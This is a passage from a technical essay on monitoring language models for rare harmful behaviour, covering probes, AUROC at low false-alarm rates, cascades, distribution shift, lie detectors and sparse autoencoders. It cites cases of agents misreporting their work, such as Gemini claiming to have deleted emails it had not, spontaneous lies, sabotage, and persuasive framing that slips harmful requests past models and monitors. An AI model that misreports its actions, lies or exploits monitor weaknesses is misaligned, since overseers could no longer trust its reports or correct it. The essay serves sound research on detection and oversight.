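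Increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena for all four probe types on all three agents, although three of the twelve gains could have been due to chance. Most gains were between 0.002 and 0.026.

The Gaussian calculation predicts almost no gain at this size. For d = 4,096 and equal numbers of both classes, the extra data would lower the shift needed to catch half the harmful inputs only from 3.77 to 3.73, so something else must explain the continuing gains. The larger probes have millions of parameters to fit, and the training falsehoods differ from the sabotage in the test, so more data may help by covering more kinds of falsehood. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the number of kinds and held the amount of data fixed, variety made little difference in the larger training sets.

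### What a high AUROC can hide

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that misreport their own work. Its benchmark puts agents under pressure during everyday tasks, for example by limiting how often they can query a service. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota without deleting any emails, then told the user that it had deleted them all. A language model labelled false claims by comparing each agent's reports with the record of its actions.

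They trained a logistic-regression probe to detect such claims. Because Gemini's activations are not public, they fed the transcripts of its runs to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations at layer 27. The highest token score in a run became the score of the whole run. On 37 runs with a false claim and 295 without, the AUROC was 0.979. The detection rates were:

| False-alarm rate per turn | Runs with false claims detected | Detection expected from Gaussian scores with the same AUROC |
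|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 71% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 79% |
| 5% | 100% | 89% |

The probe misses about four out of five false reports at a 1% false-alarm rate, despite an AUROC that most readers would call excellent. Evidently a small share of honest turns score higher than most of the false reports. The 18.9% detection rate is seven runs out of 37, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The last column is only a rough guide, because the false-alarm rates count turns while the AUROC compares whole runs.

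AUROC can hide this because it equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. False-alarm rates below 1% are only a hundredth of that range, so a detector that caught nothing at those rates could still have an AUROC of 0.99. The problem is worse at the rate needed in the running example, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.9999 could catch no harmful inputs at any false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000.

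None of the three thresholds would be usable if false reports were rare. If 1 run in 10,000 contained a false report, and the false-alarm rates applied to whole runs, precision would be between 0.2% and 0.3% at every threshold. The runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be up to 16 times the rate per turn.

### Cascades

A probe with many false alarms can still be useful if a second check, which uses more compute, examines whatever it flags. This is called a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on object detection, in which a fast first layer rejected most of an image and slower layers examined the difficult parts. It also cites a 2025 finding by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues that a probe followed by a language model keeps most of the language model's performance while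 using little more compute than the probe alone.

Suppose a probe in the running example catches 90% of harmful inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate, so that the second check runs on about 1% of the million inputs. If D₁ and F₁ are the detection and false-alarm rates of the probe, and D₂ and F₂ are those of the second check on the inputs it receives, then

precision = εD₁D₂ / (εD₁D₂ + (1 − ε)F₁F₂).

How much the second check adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the probe. Suppose it would also catch 90% of harmful inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate if it ran on all the inputs. In the Gaussian model, the results are:

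| Method | Harmful inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check with independent noise | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Second check with noise correlated at 0.5 | 83 | about 1,290 | 6% |

Most of the benefit disappears at a correlation of 0.5, because the second check then tends to flag the same harmless inputs as the probe. The developer therefore has to measure the second check's false-alarm rate on inputs the probe has already flagged.

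Combining the probe's score with the second check's score works better than requiring each to exceed its own threshold. If the probe sends the top 10% of inputs to the second check and the developer averages the two scores, the cascade catches about 91 harmful inputs with about 100 false alarms, assuming the noise in the two scores is independent. This takes ten times as many runs of the second check.

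The second check need not be another language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a cascade inside one probe, which they call a truncated polynomial classifier. Its first stage is an ordinary linear probe, w·x + b. The second adds products of pairs of neurons, the third adds products of three, and so on. A full table of pair weights would have about 17 million entries for d = 4,096, so each stage uses only a limited number R of learned directions u₁, …, u_R and adds

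c₁(u₁·x)ᵏ + … + c_R(u_R·x)ᵏ,

where k is the number of neurons multiplied together and the c's are learned weights. Training fits one stage at a time and leaves the earlier stages unchanged, so the probe works wherever the calculation stops. For each input:

1. Compute the linear score and turn it into a probability of harm.
2. If the probability is below a chosen limit τ or above 1 − τ, stop and return the score.
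3. Otherwise add the next stage and check again, until no stages are left.

Oldfield and colleagues tested this on four language models with up to 30 billion parameters, using a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them deliberately misleading. On some models, the full polynomial was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe for particular kinds of harmful prompt. The cascade performed about as well as the full polynomial but used, on average, slightly more parameters per input than the linear probe.

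In the idealised model, harm only shifts the activations along v, so the score along v already contains all the evidence in the vector, and later stages that compute polynomials of the same activations would add nothing. The gains from these stages suggest that harmful prompts in real models do more than shift the activations in one direction. A second check that uses other layers or the text itself could add evidence even in the idealised model.

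The stopping rule also needs to change when harm is rare. If a probe was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but only 1 in 10,000 inputs is harmful in use, an input it scores as 99% likely to be harmful has only about a 1% chance of being harmful. If the cascade stopped early on such inputs, it would flag thousands of harmless ones without a second check.

McKenzie and colleagues' rule has a similar problem. It sends the inputs whose probe scores are closest to the median to a language model, which worked better on their test sets than using the probe or the language model alone. Half the conversations in those sets were high-stakes, so the median fell between the two groups. In the running example, the median input is an ordinary harmless one, so this rule would use nearly all of the second check's computation on inputs there is no reason to suspect. A cascade for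 rare harm should instead clear only low-scoring inputs early and pass every high-scoring one to the next check.

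## Do probes still work on inputs and behaviour they were not trained on?

In the Gaussian model, a probe trained on a thousand harmful examples is nearly as good as one built from the exact v. This assumes that the training examples carry the same signal as the harm the probe must later detect, and that harmless inputs stay the same. Neither assumption is likely to hold when harm is rare. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to search ten million inputs to find a thousand natural examples. If the model has not yet shown the behaviour, there are no natural examples to find.

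Developers therefore use substitutes. They instruct a model to misbehave, have another model write examples, or use examples of a related behaviour that is easier to collect. The harmless examples are often substitutes too, since they come from public datasets or older traffic.

### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose a probe reads exactly along v, and the harmful inputs have a shift of 5. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the probe catches 90% of them. Then users start writing in a new format, and the scores of all harmless inputs rise by the same amount while the threshold stays where it was:

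| Rise in harmless scores | False-alarm rate, threshold set for 1% | False-alarm rate, threshold set for 0.01% | Precision at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.064% | 12% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.33% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 37% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

A rise of 1 multiplies the false alarms by 9 at the looser threshold and by 33 at the stricter one, because the Gaussian tail falls off faster further out. The low false-alarm rates needed to detect rare harm are therefore the most sensitive to such a rise. The AUROC falls only from 0.9998 to 0.998.

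A rise of 1 is small in activation space, where a typical noise vector has a length of 64. A shift in a small part of the traffic can also cause most of the false alarms. If 1% of the harmless inputs come from a new source and score 2 higher, they cause about 430 false alarms, compared with about 100 from the other 99%.

A rise in scores across all traffic is easy to notice, because the average of 100 harmless scores normally varies by only about 0.1. The developer can then raise the threshold by 1 to restore the false-alarm rate. But if the harmful scores have not risen too, raising the threshold reduces detection from 90% to 61%.

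Training a probe on substitute examples of harm causes missed detections rather than false alarms. If the learned direction has a cosine of 0.5 with v, harmful inputs shift the probe's score by 2.5 instead of 5. Its AUROC is still 0.96, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% it detects only 11% of the harmful inputs.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how Google DeepMind ran into both problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model processes a prompt. The task is difficult because attackers and defenders make similar requests. The harmless examples included questions about how past breaches happened and requests to check code for vulnerabilities.

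The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They also tested the probes on known jailbreaks, attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and very long prompts. The long prompts combined a short request with code from public repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe can fail simply because an input is long. If a harmful request takes up 1,000 of 900,000 tokens, averaging the token scores dilutes its signal 900-fold. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution but raises more false alarms on long inputs. If the noise in the token scores is independent, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts would flag nearly every harmless 900,000-token prompt.

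The researchers tried several ways to avoid this problem. An attention probe averages the token scores using learned weights. Their MultiMax probe computes several scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across the tokens and adds these values. Their rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. They also searched about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. The designs they selected resembled MultiMax.

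The table gives error rates for some of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompt:

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 14% | 11% | 2% | 5% | 3% | 14% |
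| Attention | 0% | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9% | 1% | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Rolling attention | 1.2% | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% |

The averaging probe misses 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones. The probe that uses the highest moving average finds the long attacks but also flags 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The rolling attention probe largely solves the problem without any long training examples. Adding long examples to an ordinary attention probe's training data works about as well, but training then takes 22 times as much compute.

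The researchers scored each classifier by a weighted average of its error rates, counting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Rolling attention had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The researchers write that a variant of this probe outperformed every language model, but in their results Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had lower errors. A cascade that sent uncertain cases to Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, although the error bars are wide, and cost about a fiftieth as much.

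They also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. This usually helped little, lowering the error by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Another starting point often did much better on the test data, but they couldn't have identified it from the validation data, which contained no long prompts, conversations or jailbreaks.

This work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but the rolling attention probe still misses a quarter of multi-turn attacks and 42% of rewritten ones. An attacker who tries three independent rewrites would get at least one past it about 80% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probe also flags 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts. If 1 in 10,000 prompts were an attack, about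 1.3% of the short prompts it flagged would be attacks.

### Lies on request and spontaneous lies

The Gemini probes had to detect the same kind of harm in new settings. Lie detectors face a further problem: a model may lie differently when told to than when unprompted. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained detectors to select which of a model's responses an expert should check during further training. Each detector is a linear probe on the middle layer's activations at the end of the response.

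In their scenarios, the model has information about something embarrassing, such as a data breach, and a user asks a question that should lead the model to mention it. To collect lies, they usually added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response" while the model was writing. Sometimes the model lied without being told to, which accounted for 271 of the 2,979 lies in the test set for Llama 3.1 8B and 122 of the 2,928 for Llama 3.3 70B.

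The paired AUROC is the probability that a lie scores higher than a truthful response to the same prompt. It was between 0.90 and 1.00 for prompted lies. For spontaneous lies, detectors trained on the model's own responses scored 0.61 on the 8B model and 0.72 on the 70B model, while detectors trained on responses from other sources scored 0.54 and 0.53 respectively. At the threshold used, the detector caught 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

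The ordinary AUROC over all the lies was 0.94 and 0.98. This failure doesn't show up in those figures because over 90% of the lies were prompted, so the result for spontaneous lies hardly affected them.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the embarrassing fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did. In one case, both responses admitted that explosives had passed through a checkpoint. Some of the supposed lies may also have been truthful, since GPT-4o-mini had labelled the responses. (A larger model, GPT-4o, which judged responses elsewhere in the study, agreed with human labels 86% of the time.)

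Mislabelling alone could explain the result only if it were very common. Suppose the detector has a paired AUROC of 0.95 on real spontaneous lies and 0.5 on truthful responses mislabelled as lies. About half of the supposed lies would have to be mislabelled to bring the average down to 0.72, and more than 90% to bring it down to 0.53. A more likely explanation is that subtle lies are harder to detect, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of subtlety from that of spontaneity. Separating the two would require prompted lies that are equally subtle. The distinction may matter little for a monitor, since there is no reason to expect a model's unprompted lies to be crude.

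### Does a harm probe read the request or the coming refusal?

A probe can also learn the wrong property from correctly labelled examples. Language models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a probe trained to recognise harmful requests may learn to detect only whether the model is about to refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) calls these two signals the judgment of the request and the plan to refuse. A monitor that detects only the plan to refuse can do well on a standard test, but it can't catch a harmful request that the model has no plan to refuse.

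Researchers tested 38 readers on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A reader is a way of scoring activations, defined by its type of probe, its training set and the token it reads. Some read the last token of the user's request, and others read the last token before the reply. The readers included Latent Guard, a published monitor that measures whether an activation vector points more towards the average harmful example or the average harmless one, and averages the result over all layers.

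To find out which signal a reader picks up, they used prompts on which two models disagree:

1. Take the prompts that exactly one of models A and B refuses.
2. Compute the AUROC with which A's reader separates the prompts A refused from those it answered.
3. Do the same for B's reader and B's refusals.
4. Add the two AUROCs and subtract 1.

If both readers judged only the text, and in the same way, they would rank the prompts identically. Whatever helped to predict A's refusals would then hurt equally in predicting B's, and the result would be 0. A reader that follows its own model's decisions gives a positive result. Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, the probability that the model's reply starts with a typical refusal word scored 0.45. (A judgment of the request and a plan that all models share would both score 0, so the test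 cannot tell them apart.)

For the main detection test, Mishra and colleagues used 2,248 reworded prompts. Some were harmful requests with misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers. Others were harmless requests in similar wrappers or with alarming words, such as a request for synonyms to "murder" in an essay. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They set each reader's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, and compared it with classifiers that saw only the text:

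| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 0.81 | 40% |

On prompts like those used in training, every method that reads activations had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On reworded prompts, the version of Latent Guard that reads activations at the end of the request did worse than a text classifier that only weighs words and pairs of words. The linear probe did about as well as a text classifier using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small separate model computes to summarise a text's meaning. The linear probe and both text classifiers learned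 from 2,000 examples of each class, and Latent Guard learned from 100.

The best result, 44%, came from a reader that follows the model's decision. The 44% and 32% are separate medians over the 15 models, so their 12-point difference overstates the typical improvement. The median gain per model was 7.4 points.

More training data made some probes worse. With 100 examples of each class, a linear probe just before the reply caught 8.2 points more of the harmful examples than the model's refusals did. With 2,000 examples of each class, it caught 2.5 points less than the refusals and followed the model's decisions less closely. Of the 38 probes, all those that clearly caught more than the refusals also followed the model's decisions closely. This suggests that they were detecting the decision to refuse rather than harm itself, since more examples of harm should have improved a harm detector.

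### Catching what the model lets through

A monitor adds little protection by flagging requests the model refuses anyway, so its detection rate on harmful requests that the model answers matters most. At the median rates in this study, the typical model refuses 32 of 100 harmful prompts. Latent Guard, applied just before the reply, flags 30 of those 32 but only 12 of the 68 that the model answers, so it misses more than four fifths of the prompts for which it is most needed.

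Even those 12 overstate the benefit, because Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 harmful prompts counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Some of the flagged replies complied fully, including a fake news report of a coming earthquake, but the study does not establish how many.

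Persuasive framing can get a harmful request past both the model and the detectors. When a request for ways to fabricate invoices mentioned fraud prevention, Gemma 3 12B answered it, and neither Llama Guard 3 nor the activation-based detectors shown for that example flagged it. On three models that the researchers examined more closely, between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasive prompts got past the model, Latent Guard at both positions and Llama Guard 3.

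A developer who wants an independent check should therefore train the probe on harmful requests that the model answers, and measure detection on those alone. A separate model may help because it doesn't share the monitored model's decision, but the same framing can mislead it too. In the text-only comparison, activations added little for recognising harmful requests, which are visible in the prompt. That finding may not apply to a model that hides its own sabotage, because a deliberate bug in otherwise ordinary code may be visible only in the activations.

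### Where transfer has worked

Some probes work well outside their training data. The rolling attention probe missed only 2% of known jailbreaks, although its training data contained none. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier on persuasively framed requests, and it did better on all 15 models. The FIBS probes, trained only on false statements, caught many acts of sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that linear probes trained on factual falsehoods can detect strategic deception, for example in simulated insider trading.

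Hollinsworth and colleagues found that training on different data can increase false alarms. In their transfer tests, they trained detectors on other datasets, including one with only 612 simple true or false statements, and applied them to the scenarios about embarrassing facts. On Llama models, these detectors worked reasonably well, but with more false alarms. On Qwen models, a detector that caught 90% of the lies flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. At the same detection rate, detectors trained on the scenarios themselves flagged under 3% of truthful responses for all models with more than 1 billion parameters. The source of the training responses also mattered. On the 8B Llama model, detectors trained on responses from other sources flagged more than half of the model's own truthful responses at the highest detection rates.

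A transferred probe may thus rank most harmful inputs above most harmless ones and yet be useless for detecting harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 inputs. Setting a new threshold on current traffic can restore the false-alarm rate, and this requires few labels because nearly all the traffic is harmless. A new threshold does not help if the probe never learned to detect the relevant signal, as with the spontaneous lies.

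### Controls for a credible test

A test of whether a probe will work in use needs at least these controls:

- Text baselines. Train simple text classifiers on the same examples as the probe. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' data, the 70B model's lies averaged 242 tokens and its truthful responses 291, so even length carries some information. They did not compare their probes with detectors that read only the text.
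- Hard harmless examples. Include harmless inputs that share the topic, wording and format of the harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which probes' AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on harmful and harmless prompts about the same topics. One kind of hard example is not enough. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words, their linear probe caught 47 points more harm than the model's refusal did, but it flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers.
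- Matched false-alarm rates. Compare detectors at the same false-alarm rate, and at one low enough for the intended use. Mishra and colleagues had 536 harmless prompts, of which a typical model refused about 24. This is enough to compare detectors at a rate of 4.5%, but says almost nothing about 0.01%. The threshold should come from different data than the final test.
- Held-out behaviours. Keep entire kinds of harm out of training, and also out of the choice of layer, probe design and threshold. Rewrites of one prompt must all stay on the same side of the split. Results for each kind should appear separately, with natural cases apart from prompted ones. A few dozen natural cases can reveal that a probe fails, even if they are too few to measure its detection rate precisely.

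## Do sparse autoencoders find rare features?

Training a probe requires examples of a behaviour that somebody has already thought of. A developer who doesn't know what to look for could instead search a list of everything the activations represent for anything alarming. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most popular attempt to produce such a list. They learn feature directions from unlabelled activations, so they can find a feature before anyone has named it. However, a feature that occurs on only 1 in 10,000 inputs is difficult for an SAE to learn at all.

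### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites an activation vector x using a few of the M latents in its dictionary, where M is usually much larger than the width d. Each latent i has an encoder direction wᵢ, which decides whether the latent is active, and a decoder direction uᵢ, which helps to rebuild the vector. For each input:

1. Compute wᵢ·x + bᵢ for every latent, where bᵢ is a learned constant, and replace negative results with 0. This gives the latent's activation fᵢ.
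2. In a top-k SAE, keep the k largest activations and set the others to 0. An SAE that uses an L1 penalty skips this step.
3. Add up f₁u₁ + … + f_M u_M and a constant vector to get the reconstruction x̂.

Training adjusts the directions and constants to make x̂ resemble x. A top-k SAE minimises the average squared length of x − x̂. The L1 version minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖u₁‖ + … + f_M‖u_M‖),

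where a larger λ makes fewer latents active. The factor ‖uᵢ‖ stops the SAE from evading the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three L1 sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of latents in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. Most dead latents are probably wasted capacity. But a latent that tracked a feature occurring once in a billion tokens would also not fire on 99% of such samples, so a developer who discarded dead latents could discard very rare features with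 them.

### What the training loss rewards

Suppose one latent has the direction v and fires exactly on the harmful inputs. It reduces the squared error by about μ² on each harmful input, which is about εμ² on average over all inputs. This average reduction is 0.01 for a feature with a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a shift of 10, and 0.04 for a feature with a rate of 1 in 100 and a shift of 2. If the autoencoder can represent only one of these features, training favours the common one, although the rare one is much easier to detect on any single input that has it.

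Since εμ² is also the variance that the feature adds along v, reconstruction loss ranks features the same way PCA does. The gain of 0.01 is also very small compared with the error that remains. A noise vector has a squared length of about 4,096, so an SAE that explains 65% of it leaves about 1,430 unexplained.

The L1 penalty changes the ranking. For an input with score s along v, the best activation is s − λ/2, and the latent then lowers the loss by (s − λ/2)². Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5 after rescaling the activations to an average squared length of d, which matches the idealised model. Scores below 2.5 therefore save nothing. Noise scores above 2.5 save about 0.0012 per input along any direction, and the last column of the table gives what the feature adds to that:

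| Rate | Shift μ | Saving without penalty | Extra saving with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

With the penalty, a latent gains more from the rare feature with a shift of 10 than from the common one with a shift of 2. If the rare feature's shift is only 5, however, a latent gains less from it than from noise along a random direction.

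A top-k rule sets a different threshold. With 131,072 latents and k = 128, noise alone puts about 128 latents above a score of 3.1 on every input. A feature that shifts its latent's score by much less than that would rarely put it among the k largest, even if the dictionary contained the feature's exact direction. In a real network, other features take many of the k places, which raises the threshold further.

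### Concept frequency and dictionary size

In their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. To see what determined whether a concept had its own latent, they tested 100 to 200 chemical elements and similar numbers of cities, animals and foods. They ran a prompt naming each one, had a language model describe the five most active latents, and asked a person whether any description identified that concept.

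A concept's frequency in the training text largely explained whether it had its own latent. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so it typically included concepts that occurred at least once in about 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

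In the running example, the result of applying this rule depends on how many tokens the harmful feature is active on. If it is active throughout the affected responses, it occurs on about 1 in 10,000 tokens, and a dictionary with 10,000 live latents might contain it. If it is active on just one token of a 1,000-token response, it occurs on 1 in 10 million tokens, which is close to the limit of the largest dictionary. Training compute grows with the number of latents times the amount of data, and Templeton and colleagues expect the data needed to grow with the number of latents. Finding a feature ten times rarer would then take about a hundred times as much compute.

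The rule is based on names of things, which a model represents strongly at the token where they appear, so it does not cover weak features. It also concerns frequency in the SAE's training text. That text may contain no examples of a behaviour that appears only when the model is in use. Claude's training text was very similar to the SAE's, so the experiment does not show whether frequency in the SAE's text or in Claude's matters. A latent labelled "deception" may also respond to stories about lying, and Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

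More recent measurements, from October 2026, also support the link with frequency. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector. The training set had 90 million texts, so a feature with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have occurred about 9,000 times. They counted two directions as the same feature if their cosine was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, and more common features were more likely to have one. They did not test whether the SAEs contained particular rare features known in advance.

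### What the theory guarantees

SAEs are a fast version of an older method called dictionary learning, which also assumes that each vector is a sum of a few directions from an unknown dictionary. The older algorithms typically alternate between searching for the best sparse description of each vector with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that these algorithms often recover the same dictionary every time, but become too slow at the millions or billions of tokens that language models require. An SAE replaces the search with a single matrix multiplication, which makes it fast, but the older algorithms' guarantees no longer apply directly.

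Even the SAE with the lowest possible loss can get the features wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The first feature has one dimension to itself, while the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first and the third is missing. This is a limit of the data as much as of the SAE, because the vector would be the same whenever the second feature is 0.2 stronger than the third.

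Cui and colleagues also prove an exception. If features are so sparse that practically no two are active together, nothing interferes with the active one, and the best SAE recovers every feature exactly. This exception does not apply to a single rare feature among common ones. If a harmful feature is active on 1 in 10,000 inputs and a hundred other features are active on those same inputs, they still interfere with it.

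The analysis leaves out the L1 penalty, and without some sparsity rule the best solution may not involve the true features at all. An SAE with twice as many latents as input dimensions can reconstruct every input perfectly by using one latent for the positive values of each coordinate and another for the negative values.

A good solution is also useless if training does not reach it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, designed a training method that gives each latent a target for how often it should fire. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who built anomaly detectors from SAE latents.) They proved that a simplified version recovers every feature under these main assumptions:

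- Each activation vector is an exact sum of a small number of features with random directions.
- Any two features rarely occur together.
- There are enough latents.
- No feature is much rarer than the most common one.

The last condition is the obstacle for rare behaviour. In a simulation with 384 features in 100 dimensions, Chen and colleagues made half the features rarer than the rest. When all latents had the same target activation frequency, recovery dropped sharply once the rarer features were less than 30% as frequent as the common ones. When groups of latents had different targets, training still recovered a good share of the rarer features when they were less than 10% as frequent as the common ones.

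In theory, this helps because a latent tends to learn features whose frequency is below its own target but above roughly the square of that target. For a feature with a rate of 1 in 10,000, the target should lie between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 100. A developer looking for rare features could reserve part of the dictionary for latents with targets in that range. However, the number of latents the theorem requires is far too high to use for planning. With three equally strong features per vector and a target of 1 in 100, it requires about a million latents per feature, while the simulations needed at most three per feature.

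Nelson and colleagues ask whether two training runs would give the same answer if the data were unlimited. They prove that having the same dictionary does not guarantee the same activations. Suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular directions and a third halfway between them. An input that lies along the third can be written exactly with that latent alone or with the other two, so a latent that flags an input after one run may be silent on it after the next. They show that activations are nearly unique if the dictionary satisfies

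(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Uf‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

for a small δ, along with conditions on the data and the reconstruction error. Here f is any list of activations that uses only latents active on one of two observed inputs, and U is the table of decoder directions. The example fails this test because activations of 1, 1 and −√2 cancel out completely. Nelson and colleagues report that the dictionaries they trained satisfy the condition approximately.

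Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every feature, and the October 2026 theory concerns what they learn in that case. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that the activations are sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features. They prove that a nearly optimal dictionary with m latents, at the right sparsity level, contains every feature whose frequency is at least

C · T(m),

where T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. For a feature with a rate of 1 in 10,000, all the features that don't fit into the dictionary would have to add up to less than 1 in 10,000, even with C = 1.

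This guarantee is much weaker than what Templeton and colleagues observed. Under Zipf's law, the hundredth most common feature is a hundredth as frequent as the first. If feature frequencies follow this law and the network has three times as many features as the dictionary has latents, even the most common feature fails the condition. If frequencies instead fall with the square of the rank, the theorem covers about √m features, or around 360 for m = 131,072, ignoring constants. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations, so they believe the bound can be improved.

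Two assumptions limit what these theorems imply for monitoring. The three recovery results assume no background noise, so they don't establish how large μ must be. Their basic versions also exclude a feature that occurs only alongside another, as sabotage would if the model sabotaged only code. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for such "parent" and "child" features, but it assumes that one of two children is always active when the parent is, whereas a sabotage feature would be absent from nearly all coding requests.

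### Splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, one latent is often replaced by several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Splitting spreads the already scarce evidence of a rare behaviour across several latents. If ten latents each responded to a different kind of sabotage, each would fire on about ten of the 100 harmful inputs in the running example, and a developer would have to notice that the ten latents are related.

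Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead, and its direction included a component of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component, the latent no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

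The sparsity rule causes this. Suppose a parent and a child feature have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. The L1 penalty is 2λ if each feature has its own latent, but √2λ, or about 1.41λ, if a single latent represents their sum. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training pushes towards the merged latent. Under a top-k rule, merging frees one of the k places.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. One, the parent, was active on 25% of inputs. Another, the child, was active on 5%, always together with the parent. The parent's latent fired only when the child was absent, so it missed a fifth of the inputs where the parent was active. When the child was independent of the parent, the SAE recovered all four features perfectly.

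Absorption affects a monitor differently depending on whether the harmful feature is the parent or the child. If it is a rare child of a common feature, its latent can still fire on the right inputs, though the latent's direction will include part of the parent's direction. If it is a parent, such as deception in general, a latent that seems to detect deception may miss specific kinds that have their own latents. Checking only the inputs on which the latent fires would not reveal these misses.

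### Setting the sparsity level

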